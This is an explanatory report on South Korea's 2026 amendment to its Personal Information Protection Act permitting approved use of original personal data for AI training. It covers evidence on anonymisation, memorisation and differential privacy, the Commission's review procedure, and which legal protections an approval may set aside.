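Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, report on a 2024 competition to disguise voices while preserving the words and the speaker's emotion. Each entry reproduced a recorded sentence in another voice. The organisers then measured how often speaker recognition software made mistakes. Its error rate was 4.6% with undisguised voices, and a rate of 50% would mean it was guessing.

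Anonymisation preserved the words fairly well, but emotion much less well. A speech recogniser got 1.85% of words wrong in the original recordings and between 3.2% and 4.8% in recordings anonymised by the competition entries in the strongest privacy class, where speaker recognition failed at least 40% of the time. An emotion recogniser averaged 71% accuracy across four emotions in the original speech, but only 47% with the best entry in that class that followed the competition's rules. Guessing would give 25%. Sadness was the hardest to preserve, and with several entries the recogniser almost never detected it.

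A company that wants to detect distress in callers' voices therefore has a better case for using original recordings than one that wants to transcribe what they say. But the organisers had trained both recognisers on original speech and tested them on disguised speech, so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar voices rather than lost information. It's also unclear how the results would carry over to a Korean help line, because the word tests used clean recordings of English audiobooks and the emotion tests used conversations between ten actors, which are both quite unlike a call from an elderly person with a strong regional accent on a bad line.

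The competition also shows that developers can easily overestimate the protection. In a follow-up contest, other researchers built stronger speaker recognition attacks, and systems that had reached the 40% class fell to the class that starts at 20%. Even disguising a voice perfectly does not change the words, so a caller who reads out her name and address can still be identified.

Developers have less reason to insist on original voices for medical speech than one might expect. *Addressing challenges in speaker anonymization to maintain utility while ensuring privacy* (Tayebi Arasteh, Arias-Vergara and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models detected speech disorders in original and anonymised recordings of more than 2,700 German speakers. Overall accuracy barely changed, though the effect varied by disorder. Accuracy improved slightly for dysglossia, in which damage to the tongue or other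 speech organs affects pronunciation.

In *Perceptual implications of automatic anonymization in pathological speech* (2025), ten listeners rated the quality of original recordings at 79 out of 100 on average and anonymised ones at 49. These ratings measure how the recordings sound to people, so they do not show that anonymised recordings are useless for training.

### Medical notes

Written text is easier to alter, because software can replace one name with another without disturbing the rest of the sentence. Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis (2024), in *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models*, tested how such replacements affect models trained on Swedish hospital records. They used two versions of a language model, one trained on about 2.8 billion words of original records and the other on the same records with realistic replacements for names, places and other identifying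 details. They then trained 300 models for five medical tasks, using different combinations of original and pseudonymised data. Pseudonymising the data at both stages did not harm performance.

The way personal data is replaced affects what a model learns. Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, trained models on two versions of two million notes from a Boston hospital. In one, bracketed labels replaced patients' and doctors' details and made up 6% of the text. In the other, invented names and dates replaced the labels. When asked to fill in the word after "Dr.", the model trained on the redacted notes produced an asterisk, and the one trained on invented names produced "Jones". A company that gets poor results from training on crudely redacted text has therefore not shown that realistic replacements would fail.

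One exception is software that finds personal details. Vakili and colleagues describe an early study by Yeniterzi and colleagues in which such software's score fell from 0.862 to 0.728, out of 1, when the researchers trained it on pseudonymised records and tested it on unaltered ones. In a Swedish study of the same task, the share of personal details found fell from 85% to 50%. Invented names may be less varied than real ones, or follow patterns that real records do not.

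Most of this evidence comes from fairly small models that label or classify text. The Swedish models have a little over 100 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while large chatbots have many billions. A developer of a large generative model would need to run its own tests to show either that it needs original data or that anonymised data is enough.

### What a trained model can reveal

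Someone could steal original data while a company stores it, but the data could also leak through the finished model. Training should teach a model general patterns, but the model may also retain particular examples closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. For example, a chatbot trained on customer emails might complete a sentence with a real customer's phone number. Vakili and colleagues point to successful extractions of training data from GPT-2 and ChatGPT, although researchers have not found an effective extraction method for every kind of model.

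Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, estimated that GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training text. Memorisation increased with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appeared in the training data, and the amount of preceding text the researchers gave the model. The 1% figure covers text of every kind, so it is not a leakage rate for personal data. The effect of repetition should still worry a company with a customer archive, because the same signature or delivery address may appear in hundreds of messages.

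A model can also reveal personal information without reproducing its training text. Membership inference is working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, usually from how the model responds to that record. If a clinic trained a model only on records of patients with HIV, learning that someone's record was in the dataset would reveal their diagnosis.

How well membership inference attacks can detect whether a text was in a model's training data depends on how the developer trained the model. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the attacks they tested were barely better than guessing in most settings. They attributed this partly to the enormous training datasets and the small number of times each text was used in training. The result is less reassuring for a company that trains a model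 many times over on its own small archive.

The Commission's December 2024 model for managing AI privacy risks lists the memorisation and disclosure of training data as a danger in generative AI, recommendation systems and systems that evaluate people, according to Shin & Kim. Its suggested remedies include removing duplicates from the training data, considering synthetic data and filtering the model's inputs and outputs. The Commission's August 2025 guide on generative AI also recommends deleting, pseudonymising or anonymising sensitive and unique identification information, according to KLRI.

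The risk also depends on what the model outputs. A model that predicts whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb outputs a predicted movement, so it is unlikely to reveal a face, whereas a chatbot trained on private messages could reproduce sentences from them. An applicant developing such a chatbot should therefore have to provide much stronger evidence that the risk is manifestly low.

Pseudonymising the training data reduces these risks but does not remove them. Vakili and colleagues stress that software for finding personal details always misses some, and a model can memorise a name that the software missed. The risk is greater with original data because it still contains every name.

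### Synthetic data and federated learning

Synthetic data consists of artificial examples that resemble real ones. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) describes a compact model that finds personal details in Dutch medical notes. Its developers trained one version only on synthetic text, tested it on real notes from hospitals and family doctors, and concluded that synthetic training was a reproducible way to build such a tool. The older models did badly at the same task after training on pseudonymised records, so a failure with one kind of altered data does not necessarily rule out the others.

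The Dutch model sometimes put personal details in the wrong category, and its developers are unsure how much this matters in practice. They also trained and tested an English version entirely on synthetic text, so its performance on real English notes is unknown. Synthetic data generally has this weakness, because a model may do very well on examples that leave out the odd abbreviations, interruptions and mistakes that make real records difficult.

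Synthetic data can also contain real people's information. Vakili and colleagues warn that the generator used to produce it may repeat parts of its own training data. If a Korean hospital trained a generator on its patients' original records, it would probably need a legal basis for that training too. Synthetic data avoids the problem more convincingly when the generator was trained on data from other lawful sources, or when people write the examples.

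Federated learning lets several organisations train a shared model without giving each other their data. Suppose five hospitals want to train a model to read scans. A central server sends each hospital a copy of the model, and each hospital trains its copy on its own scans and returns only the changes to the model's parameters. The server averages these changes, sends out an improved model and repeats the process.

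Federated learning could help a start-up that has no scans of its own. But the hospitals would still train on original scans, and would still need approval if they had collected them only for treatment. The model changes they send can also contain information about patients, and the final model, like any other, can memorise examples. The evidence therefore supports federated learning more as a safeguard for using original data than as an alternative to it.

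### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Suppose two datasets, D and D′, are identical except that D includes one more record, belonging to a patient called Ms Kim. A training method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and if the same is true with D and D′ swapped. P stands for probability and e is about 2.718. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less the result can depend on Ms Kim's record. The other number, δ (delta), is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. In practice, the training algorithm caps the influence of each example and adds random noise.

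Suppose a stranger thinks there is a 50% chance that Ms Kim's record was in the training data, and that δ is zero. If ε is 0.1, the most revealing possible result can raise the stranger's confidence only to 52.5%. If ε is 1, the limit is 73.1%. If ε is 8, it is 99.97%, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing, although real attacks may reveal far less than the limit allows. An applicant who writes only that its model "uses differential privacy" therefore gives very little information about how strong the protection is.

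The applicant should also say what counts as one record. If Ms Kim phoned a help line 50 times and the guarantee protects each call separately, the limit for all her calls together is 50 times as large, so an ε of 0.1 per call becomes 5 for Ms Kim. The same problem arises with a robot that films her front door every morning.

The noise added for differential privacy makes models less accurate. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi, Chu and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. It was right 98.3% of the time without differential privacy, 97% with an ε of 8, 95% with an ε of 2 and 90% with an ε of 0.5. On a harder task, recognising objects in small colour photographs, accuracy fell from about 80% to 73% even with an ε of 8.

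Differential privacy still greatly reduces the performance of language models. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, trained with an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of text. Google found no detectable memorisation, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Vakili and colleagues add that ε is hard to choose and interpret, and that some researchers consider differential privacy a poor fit for ordinary language. One reason is that the same private information can appear in many records. For example, six different people may mention a family's illness in their messages.

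Differential privacy can support a claim of low risk, but it may undermine the claim that a developer needs original data. If original images improve a model's performance by five points over synthetic ones, but the noise added for differential privacy lowers it by seven, the developer would get a better model from synthetic images without the noise. Developers should therefore compare models with all their safeguards in place.

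### Testing a claim that altered data will not do

A convincing application would compare original data with the best altered version the developer could reasonably make. In the COCO experiment, a developer who tried only blurring would have reported a performance loss more than twice as large as one who tried synthetic faces. The best methods are slow but feasible. Buettner and colleagues' system takes about seven seconds per frame on one graphics card, so a million frames would take 81 days, or about eight days on ten cards. A company with two years of video could start with a sample.

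The test also has to measure performance on the task in the application. The Commission could not judge from a general pedestrian-detection score whether a robot can predict when people will step into its path, and a speech model's average word error rate could look acceptable even if the model fails elderly callers. The developer should also repeat the training several times, because small differences can arise by chance, as they did in the R-LiViT experiment.

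On present evidence, the Commission has good reason to doubt applicants who want original faces just to detect people, or original names to classify medical notes. Applicants have a stronger case when they need data that preserves the emotion in a voice or the movement of whole bodies. The same is probably true of facial expressions, but a developer of care robots should still have to support the claim with measurements, perhaps from volunteers.

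The applicants with the strongest case for using original data may also have the most trouble showing that the risk is low. Voice recordings that preserve emotion tend to preserve more of the speaker's identity, and the way a person walks can help a stranger recognise them as well as help a robot predict their next step. A developer could reduce the risk by using original data only for the part of training that needs it. For example, it could use altered video to teach a care robot to detect people, and keep original faces only in a smaller set of recordings that teach it to recognise expressions. The Commission could then approve the use of 10,000 original clips instead of ten million.

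## The application and the Commission's review

A developer with good evidence that it needs original data must still persuade the Commission, and Article 28-12(2) to (6) only outlines the procedure. The Commission must decide on each application and publish information about it. Some applicants must first carry out a risk factor assessment, and the Commission may simplify its review of projects that resemble earlier ones. The enforcement decree is meant to supply the remaining details, and 이 reports that the draft covers safeguards and the review procedure. Once comments close on 4 January 2027, the government will have about nine weeks to finish the decree before the law takes effect.

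The decree will not contain all the rules either. According to BKL, the Commission will publish its own procedure for projects similar to earlier ones. In September, 장 also expected that the details of the review and of risk factor assessments would require both the decree and Commission notices. A company that wants to apply on the first day may therefore have to prepare its application before it knows all the rules.

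### What the applicant submits

BKL's advice to companies gives a good idea of what an application will contain. 장's article, which draws partly on the same firm's advice, adds details about the data. The table applies their lists to the delivery robot firm described earlier, which wants to use two years of street footage to predict when pedestrians will step into a robot's path.

| Part of the application | What the robot firm might submit |
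|---|---|
| Purpose and need for the data | A description of the model and an estimate of the collisions it would prevent |
| Why altered data is not enough | Test results for original, blurred and synthetic faces on this prediction task |
| The data | Hours of footage, places and dates, sensitivity, retention period, people with access, any transfer abroad |
| Safeguards | A closed training environment, access logs, a person in charge |
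| Measures to reduce risk | Masked number plates, a ban on face matching, removal of footage near clinics |
| Text for the public | A draft entry for the privacy policy and a summary without trade secrets |

The firm will have to decide how broadly to describe its project. If it asks to train one model once on last year's footage, the Commission can easily assess the risk, but the firm may have to apply again as soon as it changes the model. If it asks to use all its footage for "robot safety", it has more room to experiment, but the Commission cannot tell whether the risk is manifestly low without knowing what the finished models will do.

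권 advises companies in the regulatory sandbox to decide in advance which changes to the model or data should lead to a new review, and applicants under the special provisions could do the same. The robot firm could propose retraining its model on the approved footage as often as it likes, but returning to the Commission before it adds footage from another city or uses the model for anything except steering. It should also list the PIPA provisions it wants the Commission to set aside, because approval does not set them aside automatically.

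### The risk factor assessment

In a risk factor assessment, the applicant analyses the risks of its project and identifies improvements. Article 28-12(3) requires this assessment only for projects that meet criteria in the decree. The government must base these criteria on whether the project uses sensitive information or unique identification information, how it affects data subjects' rights or interests, and how serious the risk is. The applicant must submit the results before the Commission deliberates.

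A robot firm with two years of street video showing the same front doors could well need a prior assessment. 박 reports that the draft decree would require one for technology with a high risk of infringing privacy. The PIPC's English release mentions the assessment only for sensitive and unique identification information, so a firm that relied on it might conclude that ordinary street video is exempt, but 방's Korean report treats those two kinds of data as examples of high-risk processing.

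The law firms describe the duty slightly differently. BKL writes that the applicant must carry out the assessment, while Shin & Kim writes that the Commission must require the applicant to do so. If the duty applies without a request, an applicant that wrongly thinks it is exempt will submit an incomplete application. An applicant in doubt should do the assessment before applying, because producing one afterward could take longer than the review itself.

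BKL expects the assessment to cover possible privacy infringement, discrimination or bias, excessive identification risks and infringement of third parties' rights. The robot firm would have to consider whether a thief or a curious employee could use the archive to track a resident's movements, and whether the footage identifies people in more detail than the model needs. It would also have to consider people who are not in the footage, such as pedestrians in the next city where it plans to use the model.

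Checking for bias may conflict with protecting privacy. A model trained on footage of few wheelchair users may predict their movements badly, and the firm should find out before a robot hits someone. But to measure the problem, the firm has to label the wheelchair users in its footage, which creates new information about people's disabilities. It could avoid this by testing the model on recordings of volunteers.

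South Korea already has a privacy impact assessment, which Article 33 of PIPA also defines as an analysis of risk factors and possible improvements. Under the 2023 text of the Act, public institutions must assess certain large or sensitive databases, while private companies only have to make an effort to do so. A risk factor assessment, by contrast, covers a proposed use of data to develop AI. It is compulsory for private companies that meet the criteria, and the Commission considers it when deciding whether to allow the use.

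BKL suggests that companies combine the new assessment with their existing privacy impact assessments, AI impact assessments and security reviews. This would save work, but an older assessment may not cover the relevant risks. For example, a hospital may have examined who can open its patient database, but not whether a model trained on the database could reproduce a patient's record.

Public institutions must also use an assessor designated by the Commission for their privacy impact assessments. Neither BKL nor Shin & Kim mentions a similar rule for risk factor assessments, so applicants may be able to assess their own projects. Since applicants have an interest in finding few risks, the Commission should require an outside assessor for the most dangerous projects.

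### Reviewers and deadlines

On the day of the vote, 방 reported that the Commission would form an expert committee for applications. It would decide within 15 days if there had been a similar application before, and within 30 days if not. The committee will presumably advise, because Article 28-12(2) requires deliberation and resolution by the Commission itself.

These periods are provisional and will bind the Commission only if the final decree or a notice includes them. 방 reported them three months before the government published the draft decree, and neither BKL nor Shin & Kim mentions any deadline in the statute. In its English release, the Commission promises a streamlined review for similar projects but gives no number of days.

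Thirty days is a short time for reviewers to judge whether the applicant compared original and altered data fairly, look for gaps in the risk factor assessment, choose conditions and decide which legal protections to set aside. Hospital scans and a robot's street video also require different experts. The Commission took about a hundred days to investigate Iruda, although that case concerned past violations rather than a planned review of an application file. If dozens of companies apply in March 2027, the Commission may not have time to ask questions, and could approve weak applications or refuse good ones to meet the deadline.

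The length of a review therefore depends largely on whether the time an applicant spends answering questions counts toward the deadline. South Korea's Administrative Procedures Act generally lets an agency extend a processing period once, by no more than the original length, and its decree excludes the time an applicant spends completing a defective application from that period. If the same rules apply here, a 30-day review could last 60 days, plus the time the applicant needs to supply missing documents. Article 28-12 requires an actual decision, so a company could not start training just because the Commission missed its deadline.

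### Conditions on an approval

The Commission may attach conditions where necessary to protect data subjects' rights and keep the processing secure. It can then approve part of a project that it would otherwise have to refuse, for instance by limiting which footage the robot firm may use. 권's safeguards for sandbox trials include a ban on giving data to outsiders and criteria for stopping the trial. Both would also suit an approval under the special provisions.

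A deletion date would be especially useful. The draft decree's duty to destroy unneeded data may not achieve much, because a developer can nearly always claim that it needs old footage for the next improvement. Requiring the firm to delete the footage by 31 December 2028 would avoid this problem, and the firm could still apply for an extension.

However, the Commission can't make every project acceptable by attaching conditions. Suppose it doubted the social benefit of the online shop's plan to train a voice assistant for blind customers on recorded telephone orders, because the shop mainly wanted to save on staff. It could hardly solve this by ordering the shop to share the assistant with other shops, because that would neither protect the callers' rights nor make the recordings more secure. The shop has to show a sufficient social benefit in its own application.

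### The simplified review

Article 28-12(4) lets the Commission simplify its review of an AI technology or service that is substantially identical or similar to one it has already reviewed. The later applicant must still meet all three statutory conditions. The Commission could send such applications to three-member subcommittees, which must decide unanimously. PIPA already allows this for similar and recurring matters.

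The similarity can lie in a project's "substance, method, or form", in BKL's translation. Read literally, this means similarity in any one of the three is enough, which is too broad. For example, a debt collector could train a model to detect which callers are frightened, using the same method as an approved model that detects distress in emergency calls, but the debt collector's model could do far more harm. The Commission should therefore require similarity in purpose as well as in method, preferably in its notice on the procedure.

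The comparison in the provision is also between technologies, not datasets. Two robot firms might train identical models, one on footage from an office park and the other on footage from a street with an abortion clinic. The second firm could reasonably get a shorter review of whether it needs original faces, but the Commission would have to make a new assessment of the risk from its footage.

The simplified review is useful for a company that keeps improving its own model, as BKL points out, and for small firms that cannot afford to apply first. A small firm could rely on the first applicant's evidence that synthetic faces were not good enough, as long as the evidence was public and the two models did the same job. But a mistake in the first approval could be repeated in later ones, because the Commission would have half as long to notice it. The Commission should be willing to reconsider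 an earlier finding when methods of altering data improve, since a test that justified using original faces in 2027 may be out of date by 2029.

### What becomes public

After its decision, the Commission must publish the applicant's name, the main matters it reviewed and a summary of any risk factor assessment. A company that wants to use the data must also describe the use in its privacy policy. BKL translates the required contents as the purpose and type of use, while Shin & Kim translates them as the purpose and the categories of personal data. Customers would learn more from the categories, since a type of use such as "AI training" gives them very little information.

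The Commission's English release describes its duty more vaguely, as disclosing the "operational status" of the special provisions. An annual count of approvals would fit that description but would not satisfy the statute as both law firms describe it.

The duty to publish seems to cover refusals, because it applies once the Commission has completed its deliberation and resolution, whatever the result. A phone company, for example, might be listed as having been refused permission to train AI on its customers' complaints. This would embarrass the company but help others see where the limits are. 권 similarly asks regulators to publish sandbox failures and the reasons for stopping trials. A company that expects a refusal may try to withdraw its application just before the decision, so the decree should specify whether the Commission publishes withdrawn applications.

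Publication can also expose trade secrets. BKL advises companies to consider what they need to withhold for commercial or security reasons. The robot firm has good reason to keep its model's design secret, and publishing the exact location of its archive would mainly help thieves. It has no comparable reason to hide that it uses unblurred faces, which districts it filmed or when it will delete the footage.

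It is harder to decide whether to publish the results of the firm's comparison test. Competitors could learn from them how good the firm's model is, but without them an outsider cannot judge whether the firm needed original faces. The Commission could publish the relative loss in performance from each method of altering the data, without the model's actual scores. The first applicant may object even to this, because a detailed summary could help a competitor get a simplified review. But a firm that asks for an exception to other people's legal protection should have to accept some commercial disadvantage.

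Nobody asks the people in the data for their consent, as Min notes, and the Commission publishes its information only after the decision. Neither law firm mentions any chance for them to comment on an application. A pedestrian would have to notice the robot, find out who operates it and read the firm's privacy policy to learn about the project that way. This falls well short of the clear notice and right to refuse that most participants in the Commission's online discussion valued above prior consent.

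The Commission could improve on this through its conditions. A phone company has its customers' numbers and could message them before it starts training. The robot firm cannot contact pedestrians individually, but it could put a notice on each robot with a link to a short explanation and the deletion date.

### Where applications are likely to fail

Some projects, such as the online shop's advertising model, should fail the Commission's review no matter how well the company presents them. Others will have a reasonable purpose but a poorly prepared application.

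An applicant's evidence that it needs original data will often be too weak, for example because it tested only crude blurring. An applicant may also contradict itself by arguing that it needs the signs of emotion in original recordings, then claiming in its risk factor assessment that the recordings reveal little about the callers. To resolve this contradiction, it would have to show that its safeguards address the information it wants to use.

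Old datasets may cause problems even earlier if the company cannot show that it collected them lawfully or explain why it still has them. This may be harder for large firms with many products and past mergers than for a start-up with one product and one archive.

Finally, some companies will apply too soon. An approval is of little use to a robot firm that has not yet hired anyone to build its model, because the firm would normally have to start processing the data within six months. BKL advises companies to check that the timing of their application fits their development schedule.

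### A timeline for the robot firm

Suppose the robot firm applies on 9 March 2027, the day the law takes effect, and the final decree contains the 30-day period reported in August. Periods in the table are in calendar days and exclude the day of the application.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| By 4 January 2027 | The firm comments on the draft decree |
| January to early March | It finishes its comparison test and risk factor assessment, and checks them against the final rules |
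| 9 March | It submits the application |
| 8 April | The 30-day period ends and the Commission approves the project |
| After the approval | The Commission publishes the required information, and the firm updates its privacy policy before using the footage |
| 8 October | Last day to start processing the data without a justifiable reason for delay |

The firm could not rely on the 15-day period, because the Commission would not yet have decided any similar application under the special provisions. A sandbox exemption for delivery robots probably would not count as a similar application, although the sandbox results could be useful evidence. If the 15-day period did apply, the Commission would have to decide by 24 March, and the firm would have to start by 24 September.

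If the decree counts working days, the Commission would have until about 20 April, and the latest starting date would move to about 20 October.

A request for more evidence could delay the project further. Suppose the Commission asks on 25 March for a test with synthetic faces, and the firm submits the results on 4 May. If the review period pauses between those dates, the Commission has 14 days left after 4 May and must decide by 18 May, so the firm has until 18 November to start. If the review period does not pause, the Commission must decide by 8 April, almost four weeks before the results arrive. It would probably refuse the application or ask the firm to withdraw it and apply again.

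A robot firm that already has a sandbox exemption can wait to apply. An exemption granted in May 2026 would last until May 2028 by default, so the firm could let a competitor apply first, read the published summary and then ask for the shorter review.

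## The legal protections an approval can set aside

An approval under Article 28-12 lets a company use personal data for a new purpose, but other rules in PIPA may still forbid parts of the project. A hospital with permission to train a model on old scans is still processing health information, which Article 23 restricts. If it rents computers in another country, it must also follow the rules on sending data abroad. Article 28-15 therefore lists rules that need not apply to an approved use.

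### The Judiciary Committee's change

The bill originally left some doubt about how these rules would stop applying. According to Shin & Kim's note on the version that passed the National Policy Committee in May, the listed rules "may be excluded" within the scope of the approved use, but the note does not specify who would exclude them. A company could have argued that the approval itself freed it from every rule on the list.

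The Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which cleared the bill on 29 July according to Min, ruled out that argument. BKL reports that the committee added language clarifying that approval does not automatically lift every listed rule. The Commission must decide which rules to lift, considering the characteristics and risks of each case. The table compares the two versions as the law firms describe them.

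| | Bill in May 2026 | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the listed rules | They "may be excluded" | They do not apply where the Commission has so decided |
| Who chooses the rules | Not specified | The Commission, case by case |
| A rule that the decision does not mention | Open to argument | Still applies |

The two firms list the same articles, so the committee apparently changed how the Commission lifts the rules without changing the list. "May be excluded" already suggested some choice, which fits BKL's description of the change as a clarification. The change still matters in practice because an applicant that forgets to request an exemption it needs has to go back to the Commission, and the data subjects keep their protection.

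BKL mentions no test for deciding when to lift a rule. The Commission could adopt a simple one, lifting a rule only if the project could not go ahead while complying with it. Some of the listed rules would then rarely be lifted.

### Limits on purpose

Article 18, which forbids using or providing personal data beyond the original purpose, would always pass that test. If the Commission approved a project but left Article 18 fully in force, PIPA would both permit and forbid the same training.

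Without Article 18, people can no longer expect a company to use their data only in ways related to the reason they gave it. The older exception in Article 15(3) partly protects this expectation. Under Article 14-2 of the *Enforcement Decree of the Personal Information Protection Act* (2025), a controller that relies on that exception must consider whether the further use is foreseeable, given how it collected the data and how it usually processes data. The three conditions for an AI approval do not include foreseeability. The Commission can therefore approve training a speech model on a recording of a customer complaining about a phone bill in 2022, even though the caller could hardly have foreseen that use.

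Article 19 applies to anyone who received personal data from another controller. The recipient may use the data only for the purpose it received them for, unless the data subject separately consents or another statute allows other uses. Suppose a hospital sent a patient's scans to a rehabilitation clinic to plan treatment. Without an exemption from Article 19, the clinic could not train a model on those scans, even though it obtained them lawfully. An exemption would further weaken the patient's control, because the patient may have agreed to the transfer only for treatment.

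### Notice of sources and use

If a company obtained a person's data from someone else, Article 20 requires it to tell that person, on request, where the data came from, why it processes the data, and that the person can ask it to stop. Some large controllers that receive data from others with the data subjects' consent must provide this information without being asked.

Lifting Article 20 would matter most for scraped data. Customers who call a phone company know that they did, but someone named in an old product review may never have heard of the website that copied the review. The Commission has little reason to lift the duty to answer that person's questions, since answering a few requests would rarely stop a company from developing its model.

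Article 20-2 requires large controllers to tell people regularly how they have used or provided their data, or how to look this up. The duty covers controllers that process data on at least a million people, or sensitive or unique identification information on at least 50,000. They must give notice at least once a year.

Lifting this rule would spare companies very little work. A small clinic usually falls below the thresholds, and a company without contact details for the people in its data does not have to notify them, so the robot firm would not have to send pedestrians an annual notice even if Article 20-2 stayed in force. A large phone company already sends such notices, so mentioning AI training in them would add almost no work. The company might prefer not to mention it because some customers would object, but that is a poor reason to lift the rule.

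### Sensitive information and identity numbers

Under Article 23, a controller may process sensitive information only with separate consent or where a statute requires or permits it. Sensitive information includes information about health, political opinions, union membership and sex life, as well as biometric data produced by technical means to identify a person. A numerical face template made to recognise a pedestrian is therefore sensitive, but an ordinary picture of the pedestrian's face is not automatically so.

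The Commission will often have to lift Article 23 for medical projects, because a model for detecting tumours has to learn from scans that show them. It should be more reluctant when the sensitive information is incidental. For example, a speech model for booking restaurant tables does not need the calls in which customers explain their illnesses.

Article 24 has a similar rule for unique identification information such as passport and driving licence numbers. Article 24-2 is stricter about resident registration numbers, the 13-digit numbers that the state assigns to residents. Even with the person's consent, a controller cannot process these numbers unless specified legislation or another narrow exception allows it. Lifting Article 24-2 would therefore allow a company to process them in cases where the person's consent would not be enough.

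Requests to lift Article 24-2 should usually fail because few AI projects need real resident registration numbers. A developer of software that detects forged identity cards might want pictures of genuine cards, but it could replace the digits with invented ones in the same typeface. A phone company whose callers read their numbers aloud could mute that part of the recording.

Articles 23 to 24-2 also set their own security requirements, including encryption for identity numbers. If the Commission lifts a whole article, it also lifts that article's security requirements, unless it restores them as conditions of the approval. PIPA's general security duty would still apply, but it would be safer to lift only the restriction on use and keep the encryption requirement.

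### Cameras

PIPA has separate rules for fixed and mobile cameras. The *Enforcement Decree* defines fixed devices as closed-circuit television and network cameras. Mobile devices include cameras that people wear or carry, and those mounted on movable objects such as vehicles and drones. The delivery robots' cameras are mobile devices.

Article 25 permits fixed cameras in public places only for certain purposes, such as preventing crime, protecting facilities and controlling traffic. The operator must put up signs and may not record sound. Under Article 25-2, a business can film people in public with mobile cameras if it has a legal basis for collecting the data. Without one, it can film only if it makes the filming obvious, the people filmed do not refuse, and the filming stays within reasonable limits. In either case, it must use a light, sound, sign or similar means to show that it is filming.

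These rules mainly govern filming, while an approval covers only data that a company has already collected lawfully. Lifting them can therefore only remove doubts about the later use of the footage. For example, a car park operator may have installed cameras to prevent theft, and training a model is not among the purposes for which Article 25 allows such cameras. Similarly, a pedestrian who sees a robot's light and walks on has at most accepted being filmed, because nothing about the light indicates that the footage will be used to train other robots.

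The robot firm will go on filming while it trains its model, so any exemption the Commission grants should cover the archive described in the application and state that the robots must keep their warning lights on. Otherwise the firm might think it can also ignore Article 25-2 when it films new footage.

### Processing abroad

Article 28-8 forbids a controller to provide personal data to someone abroad, entrust processing to a foreign contractor or store the data in another country, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include consent, transfers to certified recipients and transfers to countries whose protection the Commission recognises as equivalent. A company may also entrust processing abroad if this is necessary for its contract with the data subject and it tells people about the arrangement. A phone company could use that exception for a foreign billing service, but not for training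 a speech model, because the training is not necessary to provide phone service.

Both law firms say the exemption in Article 28-15 covers only the rules on entrusting data processing abroad. It would help a small developer that cannot find enough affordable computer processors in Korea and wants to rent them elsewhere. Data subjects would lose any say in which country their recordings went to, and the Commission would find it harder to inspect the servers. Neither firm lists Article 28-9, which lets the Commission order a company to stop transferring data abroad, among the provisions an approval can set aside, so the Commission should still be able to intervene.

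If the Commission lifted only the rules that a project could not comply with, its decisions on the projects discussed so far might look like this:

| Rule | Robot firm's street footage | Hospital's scans | Phone company's recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 18, purpose | Lift for training | Lift for training | Lift for training |
| Article 19, data received from others | Keep | Lift only for scans from other hospitals | Keep |
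| Articles 20 and 20-2, notice | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Article 23, sensitive information | Keep, and remove footage near clinics | Lift for health information | Keep, and remove calls about health |
| Articles 24 and 24-2, identity numbers | Keep | Keep, and remove the numbers | Keep, and silence the numbers |
| Articles 25 and 25-2, cameras | Lift for the archive, but not for new filming | Not relevant | Not relevant |
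| Article 28-8, processing abroad | Lift only if training abroad is necessary | Same | Same |

### Why the list mentions "provision"

Articles 18 and 19 limit sharing personal data as well as using it, so a hospital might argue that an exemption from them would let it give its scans to a start-up.

The rest of the text suggests otherwise. Article 28-12 permits use, and KLRI's translation of Article 2 of PIPA lists "use" and "provision" as separate kinds of processing. According to Shin & Kim's Korean summary, the exemptions apply only within the scope of using data under the special provisions, so they cannot sensibly authorise providing data.

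The word "provision" can also be explained by the headings of Articles 18 and 19. Both refer to "use and provision", so citing the whole articles brings in both terms. Lifting Article 19 has a purpose even if no data change hands, because it lets a recipient such as the rehabilitation clinic train a model on data it already holds.

The list also omits rules the drafters would have needed to include if they had wanted to allow transfers. It leaves out Article 17, the main provision on giving personal data to third parties. The item on Article 28-8 mentions entrusting data to contractors abroad but not providing data to foreign companies, which that article also governs.

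The better reading is therefore that the hospital cannot give its scans to the start-up but can hire the start-up as a contractor. The start-up would have to process the scans for the hospital and could not keep them for its own products. Article 26, which governs contractors and requires a written agreement, is not on the list either.

It is harder to say what happens when the hospital gives the start-up the finished model. If nobody can recover patients' information from the model, the hospital has provided software. But if the model can reproduce a patient's record, handing it over looks much like providing the record. The same problem arises if a phone company sells a speech model that repeats callers' addresses. The Commission should therefore ask applicants who will receive the model, even when the training data stay on site.

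### Rights and duties that remain

The Commission can lift only the listed rules when it approves a project, so it cannot remove protections that are not on the list. The unlisted protections include PIPA's general security duty (Article 29), the duty to notify people of a data breach (Article 34), and the rights to see one's data, have them corrected or deleted, and ask a controller to stop processing them (Articles 35 to 37).

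Pseudonymised data receive less of this protection. Article 28-7 exempts data that a controller has pseudonymised for statistics, research or archiving from the rights in Articles 35 to 37 and from individual breach notices. A patient can therefore have more rights over an original scan in an approved project than over a coded record in a research database. The difference makes some sense, because the controller would have to reverse the coding to find the patient's record, and original data expose the patient to more risk. Article 28-7 also shows that the Assembly could exclude these rights when it wanted to.

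The right to stop processing has already caused disputes over pseudonymised data. In *「개인정보 보호법」상 "가명처리"와 "개인정보 처리정지권" 해석의 합리화 방안 검토*, Kim Hyun-kyung discusses a court's view that pseudonymising data and using the pseudonymised data are separate acts, and that the right does not apply to the second. Kim argues that they are parts of one process. This question does not arise in an approved project that uses original data, because the data remain ordinary personal data throughout.

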